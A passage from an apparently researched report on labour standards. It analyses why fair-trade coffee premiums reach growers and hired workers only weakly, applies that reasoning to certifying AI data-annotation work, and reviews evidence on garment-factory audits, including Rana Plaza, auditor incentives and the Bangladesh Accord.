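Here r is the social premium, f is the floor price and m is the market price. The term max(0, f − m) is the gap between the floor and the market price, or zero when the market price is higher. Adding r gives the nominal premium, which is the extra money a cooperative receives on each pound it sells as fair trade. Multiplying that by s, the share of certified coffee sold as fair trade, gives the effective premium, which is the average extra money per certified pound. The cost of certification is c, which the cooperative pays on all its certified coffee, whether or not it sells as fair trade.

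In the year with a market price of 61 cents, the nominal premium is 65 cents a pound. If the cooperative sells 13% of its coffee as fair trade, the effective premium is about 8.5 cents per certified pound. If certification costs 3 cents a pound, the cooperative gains 5.5 cents. In the year with a market price of $1.30, the nominal premium is 10 cents. Even if the cooperative sells 28% of its coffee as fair trade, it earns 2.8 cents per certified pound and loses 0.2 cents after paying for certification.

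The share s depends on what other cooperatives do. Suppose the premium is 10 cents a pound, certification costs 3 cents and half of all certified coffee finds a fair-trade buyer. Certified growers then gain 2 cents a pound, so other cooperatives have a reason to join. Certifying more farmers doesn't make consumers drink more fair-trade coffee, so the same sales are spread over more certified coffee and s falls. Cooperatives keep joining until s reaches 30%, where the effective premium of 3 cents just covers the cost. Economists call this free entry, where anyone who meets the standard can join and newcomers compete away the gain.

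In the model, a higher premium leads more growers to get certified until the expected gain is again zero. With a 20-cent premium, that happens when only 15% of certified coffee sells as fair trade. Growers have to decide about certification before they know the year's coffee price, so the gain is zero only on average, with profits when prices crash and losses when they are high.

Fairtrade's rules did little to prevent this. They set no limit on the number of certified growers or the volume of coffee, and certifiers in each producer country earned a fee for every certification. De Janvry and colleagues cite an estimate that small producers able to meet the requirements could supply about seven times as much coffee as the scheme sold.

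### What a Central American association earned

To test the model, de Janvry and colleagues obtained the records of a large association of coffee cooperatives in Central America. The records cover 11,602 deliveries by the cooperatives and 3,764 sales by the association to buyers abroad from 1997 to 2009. All the association's coffee was certified, so the researchers could see directly how much of it sold as fair trade.

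Measuring the premium was harder, because growers may send their best beans to whichever market pays most, and a higher fair-trade price could then simply reflect better coffee. But the association often split a single delivery, selling one part as fair trade and the other on the ordinary market. The researchers compared prices within 1,451 such deliveries, where the coffee was identical and left in the same month. Other methods, which used all the sales and the recorded quality grades, gave similar results.

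The nominal premium was over 60 cents a pound in 2001–2003, when the world price collapsed. But the association never sold more than 28% of its coffee as fair trade, and only 13% at the worst point of the crisis. The effective premium, spread across all its coffee, therefore never exceeded 12 cents a pound. It averaged 4.4 cents over all 13 years and only 1.8 cents from 2005 to 2009.

Certification cost about 3 cents a pound, and cooperatives had to pay this themselves from 2004. Net of what they paid for certification, growers gained an average of 2.5 cents a pound over the whole period but lost 1.2 cents in 2005–2009. Free certification in the early years raised the overall average. If growers had paid 3 cents throughout, they would have gained about 1.4 cents.

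The researchers also worked out what the association would have received without fair trade, and what it would have received if buyers had taken all its coffee on fair-trade terms. These figures leave out the cost of certification:

| | No fair trade | Actual sales | All coffee sold as fair trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price (cents a pound) | 110.7 | 115.0 | 135.4 |
| Standard deviation of prices (cents) | 32.4 | 32.0 | 14.3 |

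The association got about a sixth of the possible price increase and almost none of the protection against price swings. The weak protection matters because a floor price is mainly a form of insurance. A grower might sensibly accept small losses in good years in return for help in a crash, but this insurance paid out on only a small part of the harvest.

A fair-trade gain of 2.5 cents a pound would be worth about $53 a year to the median Guatemalan grower in a cooperative, or 1.5% of household consumption, if the cooperative and the association passed on all of it. But growers received only about 38 cents of each dollar of sales. If they got the same share of the fair-trade gain, they received roughly $20 a year from it.

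The association's results may not hold everywhere. It sold an average of 22% of its coffee as fair trade. That is close to the 26% that de Janvry and colleagues give as the average of independent estimates of the worldwide share, but those estimates range from about 14% to 50%. The study also measures only prices, so it leaves out any benefit from training, credit or steadier relations with buyers. And free entry may not be the only reason the share sold as fair trade fell when the premium rose. During the crisis, fair-trade coffee cost importers twice as much as ordinary coffee, and some may have bought less of it. Either way, growers earned less than the official price per pound of certified coffee.

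Organic coffee was an exception. It made up only 2–4% of the association's sales, and all of it sold as fair trade. When a product is scarce enough, buyers take all of it, so there is no excess certification.

### Farm owners, middlemen and pickers in Costa Rica

Most growers in these cooperatives own their farms, so a higher coffee price benefits them first. The best evidence on whether it also helps the people they hire comes from Costa Rica, where farmers deliver their coffee to mills that process and sell it. Dragusanu and colleagues studied 329 mills there, covering the whole industry from 1999 to 2014. Twenty-four of the mills were certified at some point.

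Certified mills might differ from others in ways that affect their prices, so the researchers compared each mill with itself over time and removed changes that affected every mill in the same year. They found that certified mills got higher prices and earned more revenue in years when the market price fell below the fair-trade floor. Certified mills were also about five percentage points less likely to close in any given year.

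The benefit was again diluted, because certified mills seem to have sold only about 11% of their coffee as fair trade. Each time the gap between fair-trade and ordinary prices widened by one cent, these mills' average price rose by only 0.11 cents. This estimate of the share is indirect, since the national records don't separate fair-trade sales, and errors in the data could make it too low. Some cooperatives did much better than the average. Four that the researchers interviewed in 2012 said they had sold 80%, 53%, 40% and 10% of the previous year's output as fair trade.

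For the effect on people's incomes, Dragusanu and colleagues turned to annual household surveys from 2001 to 2009. They compared districts as the proportion of their coffee exports that came from certified mills rose or fell. The table shows the estimated effect of going from no certification to the average level:

| Group | Share of people working in coffee | Effect on income |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled growers, mostly farm owners | 33% | +2.2% |
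| Unskilled workers, such as pickers | 61% | No detectable effect |
| Non-farm workers, mostly middlemen and their staff | 6% | −2.6% |

Middlemen earned about 40% more than farm owners, so certification moved some money from better-off people to poorer ones. But this transfer explains only about a tenth of the owners' gain, and most of the rest came from the floor price. Middlemen lost income, and their children became less likely to attend high school. The researchers found no improvement in school enrolment for the children of owners or pickers, even though Costa Rican cooperatives often spend the social premium on schools and scholarships.

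The result for pickers is the most relevant to data work. Some pickers may still have gained, since a benefit could be too small to show up in survey data, and the study measured only short-term effects. But the market price was below the floor for nearly all of these nine years, so farm owners had more extra money to share than they would in ordinary times.

Costa Rica also has unusually strong rules for getting coffee money to farmers. A public coffee institute checks each mill's expenses and calculates the final price the mill owes its growers. The price must appear in the main newspapers, and the mill has eight days to pay. Growers have historically received about 80% of the final coffee price. But the rules don't cover what farmers pay their pickers. A farmer who gets a better price can still hire pickers at the local wage, because uncertified farms nearby pay the same.

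In an earlier study cited by Dragusanu and colleagues, Jaffee found a similar divide in Oaxaca, Mexico. Fair-trade farmers there sold their coffee for 130% more than conventional farmers but paid their workers only 7% more.

### Wages on certified farms

Results for farm workers elsewhere are no more encouraging. *Effectiveness of agricultural certification schemes for improving socio-economic outcomes* (Oya, Schaefer and colleagues, 2017) combined the best available studies of certified farming in low- and middle-income countries. Certified producers received prices about 14% higher and earned 11% more from certified crops, but their total household income did not clearly rise. Workers' wages were 13% lower where the employer was certified (likely range 3% to 22% lower).

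Oya and colleagues warn that their estimate of 13% lower wages is not an actual percentage change, because they converted different statistical measures into percentages to compare them. The estimate rests on eight studies. Four of these belong to a single research project in Ethiopia and Uganda, and they produced all the statistically significant results. The other four, taken together, showed no clear effect in either direction. Oya also worked on that project, so the review is not a fully independent check on it. A fair reading is that there was no good evidence of higher wages, and some evidence of lower ones from one large project.

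For *Fairtrade and Labour Markets in Ethiopia and Uganda*, Cramer, Johnston and colleagues studied 12 areas that produced coffee, tea or flowers. Official lists often miss seasonal workers who live in shared rooms or temporary shelters, so the researchers mapped every dwelling at their sites and drew a random sample from the 4,743 people they counted. They completed detailed questionnaires with 1,700 of them, always away from the workplace.

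In Ethiopia, daily wages for coffee and flower workers in Fairtrade areas were less than 70% of those in areas without certification. Wages for Ugandan tea workers were also lower in Fairtrade areas. In Ugandan coffee, average wages were about the same, but Fairtrade areas had lower wages once the researchers allowed for differences in workers, employers and locations. Coffee employers in Uganda's Fairtrade areas offered 68 days of work a year, compared with 91 elsewhere, and only 7% of their workers received compensation for overtime, compared with 94% elsewhere. Fairtrade areas did better on a few measures. For example, late payments were less common on Ethiopian coffee farms in those areas.

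Cramer and colleagues do not claim that Fairtrade caused these differences. The areas varied in soil, climate, roads and other available jobs, and wages in the certified ones may have been low before certification. Large farms also often paid more than small ones, and Fairtrade coffee comes mostly from smallholders. The wage gap remained when the researchers compared small farms only with other small farms, but no survey can account for every difference between two places. Their results do show that Fairtrade certification did not guarantee better pay.

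The social premium often missed the poorest workers too. One Ugandan tea cooperative used it to help pay for a health clinic, which was free only for permanent employees of the tea factory. A man called James, who had one leg and lived close to the factory, could not afford the fees, so he travelled more than five kilometres to a free government clinic. The cooperative also spent premium money on modern toilets that only its senior managers could use. At a coffee cooperative, a school supported by the premium turned away workers' children who owed fees.

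Fairtrade's structure makes this outcome fairly likely. Fairtrade historically assumed that families did nearly all the work on small farms, so its standards for those farms did not address hired labour. The cooperative's members, who are farmers, decide how to spend the premium. Pickers have no vote unless they also own a farm that belongs to the cooperative.

### Hired workers who did gain

Some hired workers have benefited a great deal. Meemken, Sellare and colleagues (2019), in *Does Fairtrade benefit farmers and rural labourers in Africa?*, surveyed 50 cocoa cooperatives in Côte d'Ivoire, half of them certified, along with 500 farmers and 500 hired workers. Some workers were employed by the cooperatives, and others worked on members' farms.

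Certification raised the annual wages of cooperative employees by 160%, after adjustment for other differences between certified and uncertified employers. The employees earned more per month and worked more months of the year. They were also 62 percentage points more likely to have a written contract, and nearly all of them received at least the minimum wage, compared with fewer than half at uncertified cooperatives. With only 25 cooperatives in each group, the exact size of the wage effect is uncertain, but a gain this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

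Workers on the members' farms saw no measurable improvement in wages, contracts or income. The farmers could have paid more, since certification had raised their living standards by 10–15%. Meemken and colleagues attribute much of the difference between farm workers and cooperative staff to inspection. Auditors visit each cooperative about once a year and check how it treats its staff, but they see only a few of its several hundred farms and rarely examine labour conditions there. *Effects of Fairtrade on the livelihoods of poor rural workers* (2019) also attributes the difference to certified cooperatives offering their members more services and so needing more employees.

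For each cooperative, an average of 15 employees gained and at least 300 farm workers did not. Someone who looked only at the cooperative's payroll would think the scheme was a great success.

Plantation workers in Ghana also seem to have benefited. In *The Role of Fairtrade Certification for Wages and Job Satisfaction*, Krumbiegel, Maertens and Wollni (2018) surveyed workers at eight pineapple companies and found higher hourly wages and greater job satisfaction on the Fairtrade plantations. They link these results to permanent contracts, training, medical care, paid leave and established trade unions. With eight companies, it is hard to separate the effect of certification from that of good management, even using statistical methods meant to do so. But as in Côte d'Ivoire, the workers who gained had an identifiable employer whom an inspector could visit.

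Newer reviews reach broadly similar conclusions. *Do smallholder farmers benefit from sustainability standards?* (Meemken, 2020) combined 97 studies and found that certified farmers received prices 20–30% higher, compared with 14% in the earlier review. For workers, Evidensia's *Driving decent work in supply chains*, which covers farming and clothing, found no general improvement in wages. In agriculture, 24% of the wage effects were negative. The review suggests this may be because many schemes aim to enforce the minimum wage rather than raise pay above it.

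Certification did more for other working conditions. ISEAL's *Driving decent work in supply chains*, a summary of the same review, reports that terms and conditions had the highest proportion of positive effects in agriculture. ISEAL is an association of certification schemes, so it has no obvious reason to understate their effect on wages. Similarly, companies assessed by Fairwork changed policies and contracts much more often than pay.

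Fairtrade (2025) gave a more favourable account, announcing an independent analysis of 122 studies and reporting significant contributions to economic security, climate resilience and gender equality. Much of this could be true without contradicting the wage evidence, since farmers who receive a higher price may well be more secure, and most studies of certification have examined farmers.

### A premium for annotation

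The coffee formula applies to data labour if hours of annotation replace pounds of coffee. In an example with invented figures, a vendor sells 100,000 hours of annotation a year and certifies all of them. Buyers who want certified work pay a premium of $1.00 an hour, but they buy only 25% of the hours. Certification costs the vendor $0.10 for every hour it sells.

0.25 × $1.00 − $0.10 = $0.15

The vendor has 15 cents an hour left, or $15,000 a year. Annotators can therefore gain at most 15 cents an hour from the $1.00 premium, although a customer who hears about it could easily think they each earn a dollar more. If the vendor passed on the full amount, someone earning $1.22 an hour, the average in the Egyptian survey, would get a rise of about 12%, and an American annotator on $15 would get 1%. If workers received only 38% of the money, as coffee growers did in Guatemala, the rise would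 be less than 6 cents an hour.

Even 15 cents would attract competitors. If more vendors obtain certificates while demand stays the same, the share of certified hours sold at a premium falls. When it reaches 10%, the vendor earns an extra 10 cents per certified hour on average and spends 10 cents on certification, so nothing is left for workers.

A demanding labour standard makes excess certification more expensive than it is for coffee. Suppose the standard also requires the vendor to raise everyone's pay by $0.30 an hour. Workers gain the 30 cents whether or not a certified buyer ordered their work. But the vendor now spends 40 cents on every hour and receives an average of only 25 cents in premiums, so it loses 15 cents an hour. It will probably leave the scheme unless it finds more certified buyers or saves money elsewhere, such as by reducing staff turnover.

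On open platforms, competition among workers can cancel out a premium. A platform might pay $4 for each hour of tasks, with workers waiting one unpaid hour for every three they work. They earn $12 in four hours, or $3 an hour. If a certified buyer raises the rate to $5, more people may log in. If waiting time then grows to two hours for every three worked, each person earns $15 in five hours, which is still $3 an hour. The platform has paid the extra dollar and more people have found some work, but nobody earns more for their time. A standard that counts waiting as paid time would prevent this, because the platform would have to pay people to wait or limit how many are waiting.

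### Certifying one buyer's project

Fairwork's certificate covers a defined project for a particular lead firm, which removes most of the excess certification problem. The vendor has a buyer before the assessment starts, so it doesn't certify hours in the hope of selling them later, and s in the formula is close to 1.

In the example, the project would be the 25,000 hours that the certified buyer wants. If the assessment still costs $10,000 and the vendor pays for it, the results are:

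| Arrangement (invented figures) | Certified hours | Hours with a $1.00 premium | Vendor's net gain per certified hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vendor | 100,000 | 25,000 | $0.15 |
| Whole vendor, after more vendors join | 100,000 | 10,000 | $0.00 |
| One project, with a premium | 25,000 | 25,000 | $0.60 |
| One project, without a premium | 25,000 | 0 | −$0.40 |

The vendor's total gain in the third row is $15,000, the same as in the first, because the cost of the assessment has not changed. But the money is spread over only a quarter of the hours, so it could make a noticeable difference to the people who work them. A shorter assessment, or a lead firm that paid for it, would leave more money.

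The last row shows the main weakness of this arrangement. Fairtrade guarantees a price but not a buyer. A project certificate comes with a buyer, but Fairwork's rules don't require a premium. The lead firm normally pays Fairwork's fee, which would reduce the vendor's loss, but the vendor still has to fund any higher wages.

A premium for annotation would also be hard to verify. Coffee has a public market price, so anyone can check whether a fair-trade buyer paid the required amount above it. Vendors and AI developers negotiate prices in private, often for tasks that no one else has ordered. Suppose a developer used to pay $6.00 an hour and now pays a base price of $5.20 plus a $1.00 premium. It can advertise a $1.00 premium, although the vendor receives only 20 cents an hour more. Checking what workers earned before and after certification would be more reliable than checking the premium.

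Project certificates could also divide a workforce. Two people in the same room might do similar work for different pay because only one of their clients has a certificate. The better-paid worker would lose the difference when the project ended, and the vendor would have to decide who got the certified work. These are reasons to prefer certificates that cover a whole vendor, but as the example shows, those need many more willing buyers.

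### Annotators and coffee pickers

Most annotators are in a similar position to the hired pickers on a coffee farm. The farm's owner keeps what remains from selling the harvest after expenses, so a higher coffee price automatically raises the owner's income. But pickers sell only their labour, and the owner can keep paying them the same wage as long as other people are willing to do the job for it.

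In data work, the vendor sells the labelled data and keeps the profit. An annotator receives a wage or a rate per task and usually has no say in the contract with the AI developer. Like coffee pickers, many annotators work only when there are orders to fill, and a vendor can replace them fairly easily. A higher price for certified data would therefore go to the vendor first, and the evidence from Costa Rica suggests that the vendor could keep the extra money.

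Platform workers are closer to independent farmers in that they are usually self-employed, but the platform or its client normally sets the price of a task, and the worker can only accept or refuse it. A closer match to the coffee farmer would be a cooperative of annotators who sold their work directly to AI developers and shared the proceeds. A developer that needs highly specialised experts may have few to choose from and have to take every hour they offer, much as buyers took all of the association's organic coffee, but such experts can often negotiate good rates without a certificate.

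The more encouraging results from Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana apply best to staffed delivery centres. An auditor can find an annotator on the payroll of a centre in Nairobi as easily as a cooperative employee or a plantation worker. A Google rater hired through one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors is harder to find, more like a cocoa worker on a cooperative member's farm. An auditor who checked only GlobalLogic's own payroll could find holiday pay and sick leave but miss the people who do the same tasks without either.

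## Do audits find and correct abuses? Evidence from garment factories

A garment factory should be easier to audit than most AI data work, because it usually has one employer, one payroll and a building to inspect. Clothing retailers have demanded such audits since the 1990s, and Human Rights Watch cites an estimate that the auditing industry earns at least $300 million a year. Yet two of the deadliest factory disasters on record happened at sites that auditors had visited months before.

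### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

On 11 September 2012, a fire killed 260 people at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, according to ECCHR's *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*. ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin, works with the survivors and families. Three weeks before the fire, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a labour standard that includes health and safety.

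According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*, RINA never visited the factory itself but subcontracted the audit to RI&CA, a Karachi firm. RI&CA had no SA8000 accreditation and was known for approving an unusually high share of Pakistani factories. RINA said in a statement quoted in Newsline's *When Foreign Watchdogs Fail* that the auditors spent ten days on site between 22 June and 5 July and found enough fire extinguishers and fire buckets. Clean Clothes Campaign reports that bars on the exits and windows kept people from escaping during the fire. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, said that it put up extinguishers only on days auditors came.

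In a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, RINA maintains that the factory met the standard at the time of the audit and that conditions changed afterwards. Extinguishers can disappear in a day, but window bars are usually permanent, so this explanation is less convincing for the bars that trapped people. Even if RINA is right, the certificate was out of date within ten weeks, so it was of little use to buyers and no use to the workers.

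Social Accountability International, which owns the standard, temporarily stopped issuing certificates in Pakistan and arranged unannounced fire inspections at the factories it had already certified. RINA later refused to sign a mediated agreement that would have paid the families and required it to improve its audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, housed five clothing factories. It collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing at least 1,134 people. Cracks had appeared in the walls the day before, but workers who raised the alarm were told the building was safe, according to the global union federation IndustriALL.

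A few months earlier, the German company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the five factories, Phantom Apparel, using the procedures of a business association, the Business Social Compliance Initiative. After the collapse, TÜV Rheinland said these procedures did not cover fire and building safety, according to Human Rights Watch (2018). But its audit report had described the building's construction quality as good. ECCHR's *More for show than safety* argues that the auditors also failed to record child labour, forced overtime, discrimination against women and the absence of trade unions, all of which a labour audit should cover. Another large auditing company, Bureau Veritas, had inspected a different factory in the building and missed several obvious building violations, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Figleaf for Fashion*.

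The standard used at Ali Enterprises covered fire safety, but the inspection either missed the dangers that killed people or quickly went out of date. At Rana Plaza, the standard didn't cover the building's structure, so auditors could follow it faithfully and still approve a factory in a building that was about to collapse. A data-work standard that leaves out unpaid waiting time has the same kind of gap.

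### Why auditors miss abuses

Most factory managers know when the auditors are coming. Several weeks' notice is enough time to unlock the exits, hang up extinguishers and send under-age workers home. Auditors also tend to interview workers inside the factory, where managers can choose who speaks and coach them. ECCHR criticises many private audits because the auditors never interview workers anywhere else.

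False records are another problem. A manager can keep one set of timesheets for the factory's own use and a second set for auditors, with shorter hours and correct overtime pay. Jason Judd and Sarosh Kuruvilla, labour researchers at Cornell University, report in The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* that more than half of 31,652 factory audits conducted in China and India over seven years relied on falsified or unreliable information. The true share could be higher, since these are presumably only the audits in which somebody noticed a problem.

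The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. A brand that gives its orders to the factories with the best audit results may therefore reward factories that falsify their records. In a later book on these audit systems, Kuruvilla argues that buyers cannot accurately measure whether suppliers comply, so they cannot reward the ones that do.

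Auditors may have financial reasons to overlook violations. An auditing firm that is paid by the factory it inspects, or hopes to be hired again next year, can lose business by writing a harsh report. A factory that wants a certificate without paying for improvements will look for a lenient auditor, and competition between auditing firms keeps audit fees and auditors' effort low.

### What affects the number of violations

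To find out how much the auditor matters, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company had carried them all out between 2004 and 2009. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare a factory with itself under different auditors. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The table shows how this number changed with the circumstances of the audit:

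| Circumstance | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | −0.6 |
| A team member has audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The best-trained team member has taken one more course | +0.14 |
| The team is all female, instead of all male | +0.35 |
| The visit is unannounced | +0.2 (could be chance) |

Audits that the supplier or its agent paid for recorded 8% fewer violations than other audits. The difference may be this small because buyers in this sample nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually had little chance to choose a lenient auditor. The conflict of interest is probably worse where suppliers also choose the auditor.

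The weak result for unannounced visits is more surprising. One possible reason is that they help auditors catch a locked door but not a false payroll, which a manager can keep ready all year. A factory can also delay auditors at the gate. The estimate is too uncertain to show that unannounced visits are useless, but it suggests they can't replace other reforms.

Auditors also recorded fewer violations the more often they had audited a factory, with 2.8 fewer at the fourth audit than at the first. The drop may reflect both real improvement and managers learning what auditors look for. Short and colleagues counted only the violations that auditors wrote down, so they could not separate the two. They also left out freedom of association and collective bargaining, because auditors interpreted those rules differently from one country to another, despite working for a large company with standard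 procedures.

### Changing who pays the auditor

A better test of auditors' incentives needs an independent measurement of what they should have found. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) had one because it studied pollution, which a second team can measure with the same instruments.

Certain factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year. Auditors need technical qualifications, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can bar anyone who files a false report. But the plants chose their own auditors and typically paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). Doing the work properly at a textile plant would cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

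The researchers and the state regulator took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under a new system, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of an honest audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
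4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them under the new one. The incentives seem to have mattered more than individual auditors' honesty. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did, according to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues.

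Pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The plants had good reason to respond because the regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity. Few labour certifiers have comparable powers, so making labour audits more honest might not improve conditions as much.

The researchers introduced all four parts as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. The parts also depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Auditors would also still gain from a reputation for leniency if they were not assigned. A certification scheme that copied only the most convenient part would probably get much less of the benefit.

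### How the Bangladesh Accord works

Brands and unions created a different system after Rana Plaza. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which began in 2013, is a contract between clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. It works as follows:

1. Each brand that signs must require its Bangladeshi suppliers to accept inspections and carry out repairs.
2. Engineers who work for the Accord, and not for the factory or a single brand, check each building for fire, electrical and structural hazards.
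3. The Accord publishes the results, along with a corrective action plan that gives a deadline for each repair.
4. Inspectors return to verify the repairs, and brands must help to make the work financially possible.
5. A factory that keeps falling behind receives warnings. If these fail, every brand in the Accord must stop buying from it.
6. If a union believes that a brand has broken the contract, it can take the brand to binding arbitration, and courts can enforce the decision.

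Unions and brands hold equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the Accord, so brands cannot weaken it on their own. The unions took two brands to arbitration under the Accord in 2016, and both cases ended in settlements.

The Accord differs from an ordinary audit mainly in what happens after an inspector finds a problem. A brand that receives a bad audit report can usually ignore it and keep buying from the factory. Under the Accord, the report is public, the factory could lose about 200 customers at once, and the brand can face a claim if it does nothing. According to Just Style, the Accord also published a list of non-compliant suppliers and the complaints it received from workers.

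Research on Gap's suppliers supports using lost orders as a penalty. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* summarises a 2019 study by Amengual and Distelhorst that compared factories just above and just below the pass mark in Gap's audits. Failing led factories to improve their compliance if Gap also threatened to reduce its orders.

### The Alliance and the Accord's successors

North American retailers, including Walmart, Target and Costco, set up a separate scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also inspected buildings and required repairs. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, it did so at more than 700 factories. But its members made more limited binding commitments, including on paying for repairs, and unions were not parties to the agreement. Nobody has randomly assigned factories to one scheme or the other, so it is hard to say how much the stronger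 contract improved results. The Alliance's members were also large buyers with a lot of influence over their suppliers.

The Alliance ended in 2018 and passed its work to an organisation called Nirapon. The Accord had hoped to stay longer, but a Bangladeshi court ordered it to stop work in the country by 30 November 2018. By the following April, the Supreme Court had postponed its decision on the Accord's appeal eight times (Wright, 2019, *Rana Plaza six years on*). In June 2020 a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), took over the inspections. Factory owners sit on its board alongside brands and unions.

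The RSC cannot legally force brands to leave a factory that makes no progress, as The Daily Star pointed out in 2022. The brands still have their own contract with the unions, now called the International Accord, which has expanded to Pakistan. But the inspectors work for the RSC, in which the factories have a say. In February 2025, three labour organisations that had signed the original agreement as witnesses warned that factory owners' influence threatened the safety gains, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh labour groups warn factory safety risks backsliding into disaster*.

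Brands are still joining the International Accord, which reached 300 signatories in September 2026, its highest number so far (Lawler, 2026, *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord*). At the end of that month, its Bangladeshi programme covered 248 brands, 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers (International Accord, *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*).

### Repairs since Rana Plaza

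The Accord's repairs are much better documented than the results of most private audits. FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update* reported that by November 2017, Accord factories had completed 80% of the required repairs, and 94.8% of the factories had removed lockable exits. Exits that would not open were one of the hazards at Ali Enterprises.

The latest detailed figures are for 30 June 2026 and come from the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The last column includes repairs that factories say are finished but inspectors have yet to check:

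| Type of hazard | Findings | Verified as corrected | Corrected or awaiting a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 156,325 | 81% | 88% |
| Escape routes | 25,559 | 75% | 89% |
| Structural strengthening | 12,428 | 74% | 79% |
| Fire alarms and detection | 3,324 | 55% | 66% |
| Fire suppression, such as sprinklers | 2,896 | 52% | 63% |
| Boilers | 23,871 | 13% | 73% |

The overall rate is almost the same as in 2017, but this does not mean that repairs stopped. New factories have joined, follow-up inspections have added more than 60,000 findings, and the RSC changed its calculation method in January 2026. The boiler figure is low partly because regular checks on boiler repairs began only in June 2025.

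The alarm and sprinkler figures are harder to excuse. These systems are expensive, but 13 years after Rana Plaza, inspectors have verified only about half of the required corrections. In the three months to June, compared with the RMG Sustainability Council's March figures, the verified share rose only from 54% to 55% for alarms and stayed at 52% for fire suppression. A public count at least makes this failure visible and stops factories from presenting a planned repair as a completed one.

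Factories paid for most of the work themselves, under pressure from brands that were also asking for lower prices. Some raised workers' production targets to recover the cost, and others closed. Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023) estimate in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* that by 2016 Bangladesh had 33.3% fewer garment factories than it would have had without the response to the disaster. Total garment employment did not noticeably fall, though it might have grown faster otherwise. Many of the factories that disappeared were probably small subcontractors, where conditions tended to be worst.

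### Safety and pay after Rana Plaza

The Accord's inspectors check buildings, not wages, so a factory can complete every repair and still pay badly. The best evidence on how both changed comes from *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023), which uses six rounds of Bangladesh's national labour survey. The paper measures how the gap between garment workers and other workers changed after the collapse, and compares that change between the districts with most of the export factories and other districts. This helps to remove trends that affected the whole country or the whole industry.

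Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, which is a large change, and wages rose by about 10%. But these estimates reflect everything that followed the disaster, including inspections, pressure from buyers and a higher legal minimum wage for the garment industry. The minimum wage increase, which came in December 2013 after workers protested, may well explain much of the rise in pay.

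The wage estimate is also less reliable than the one for conditions. In a 2020 draft that used a different comparison group, Bossavie and colleagues found that women's wages rose by 20% in 2013 but were 25% lower than expected by 2016. Conditions improved in that draft too, by 0.45 standard deviations. The published design is more convincing, but the different wage results in the draft are a reason not to rely too heavily on the 10% estimate.

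Boudreau used an experiment to separate safety from pay more clearly. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees in which workers and managers discuss hazards, but many committees did very little. In 2017 and 2018, Boudreau worked with the Alliance's 29 buyers and 84 of their supplier factories, which employed nearly 92,000 people. The buyers began enforcing the law at a randomly chosen half of the factories. They gave committee members some training, then monitored the committees for six months through reports, phone calls and visits.

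The committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments. After about four months, an index of physical safety and safety awareness had improved by 0.16 standard deviations. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15–16%. Official injury registers showed a slight rise, mostly in minor injuries, probably because workers reported more of them. An auditor relying on reported injuries could therefore have mistaken a safer factory for a more dangerous one.

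Wages, employment and productivity did not measurably change. The safety gain was still positive several months later but no longer statistically significant. Factories with good managers improved most. Badly managed ones did not improve at all, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Outside pressure seems to work better on companies that are already well managed, which is discouraging for schemes meant to reform the worst employers.

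Wages have responded more to campaigns and minimum-wage laws than to audits. Harrison and Scorse studied anti-sweatshop campaigns in 1990s Indonesia that targeted suppliers of Nike, Adidas and Reebok. According to Boudreau's summary of their 2010 paper, the campaigns led the government to raise minimum wages, and workers' real wages rose substantially. Firms bore some costs, but they found no significant effect on employment. A public campaign differs from an audit because activists can embarrass a brand over a legal wage.

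Bangladesh still sets garment pay through a government wage board. In November 2026, the board raised the monthly minimum for new workers by 36%, from 12,500 to 17,000 taka ($136), less than workers had demanded (Singsit, 2026, *Bangladesh hikes garment minimum wage by 36%, falling short of demands*). Earlier that month, after protests over the wage, Clean Clothes Campaign had asked brands to support the workers (Lawler, 2026, *Fashion brands urged to back Bangladesh workers*). Under the Accord, unions can take a signatory brand to arbitration over a missing fire door, but not over low wages.

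### Inspecting data work

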